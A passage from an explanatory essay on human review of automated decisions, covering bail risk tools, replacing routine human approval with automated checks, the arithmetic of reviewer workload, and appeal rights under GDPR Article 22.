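Bail decisions require considerable discretion, and tools with an AUC of around 0.7 are far from reliable about individuals. Under Green's scheme, a court would therefore use a tool only if it had evidence that the tool improved its judges' decisions. He also argues that frequent overrides don't make a bad tool acceptable, and that officials who don't trust an algorithm without many corrections should improve it or stop using it.

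This would spare some courts an expensive audit of a tool that does nothing. But judges also make surrogate checks without a tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the tool, and removing it would not stop the weaker ones from overreacting to an out-of-state address. Green's test should therefore apply in both directions, comparing the judges alone, the judges with the tool, and, where the law allows it, the tool alone.

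Some of his objections don't depend on accuracy. He argues that no amount of careful review can justify a system that violates people's rights, and that good oversight might make such a system harder to remove. The Dutch draft similarly warns that a long list of questions about human review can hide that the decision itself is unethical. An audit can show that a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in a surveillance programme, but not whether the programme should exist.

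### Replacing routine approval

An organisation could instead keep the system and remove the person who routinely approves its output. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had put into software. Programs are often better than people at catching mistakes that have a definite test, because they don't get bored.

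Several of the mistakes in Hall's case are of this kind. Software could add up his points again, compare his fingerprints with the conviction record, and send his lawyer an automatic message asking whether he had a reason for missing the hearing. The judge would still decide, but she would no longer be the only protection against a typing error.

Automation could also improve the remaining human review. Suppose automated checks clear 7,000 of the 10,000 cases and send 3,000 to a person. With the same 833 hours, she has nearly 17 minutes for each case instead of five. If those 3,000 contain 400 of the 500 errors, 13% of her cases are wrong instead of 5%, and people notice errors more readily when they are more common. But the other 100 errors pass unseen. She would have to catch 75% of the errors sent to her to match Reviewer B's 300, and someone would still need to review a sample of the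 cleared cases.

The automated check should also fail on different cases from the system it checks. Two copies of the same language model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds little. Ghanem recommends using different models, or conventional software with fixed rules, for the types of error they can cover. He would have people decide what the system ought to do, take responsibility for it, and stop it in an emergency.

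Removing a token reviewer could increase Europeans' legal protection. Under Article 22, a person subject to a permitted, solely automated decision based on a contract or consent can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation may avoid these duties if a reviewer appears to make the decision, so an openly automated decision with a serious appeal could be better than an automated decision that a reviewer only signs. But the appeal can't be the only safeguard, because many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for one, as Green points out, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

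Bail is a poor candidate for full automation. Someone can lose their job or home over a mistake before any appeal, and much of what the judge must weigh has no definite test. Low-stakes decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which reminder a defendant gets before a hearing, are much better candidates. Judges would have more time to read letters like Hall's if the court stopped asking them to approve these smaller decisions.
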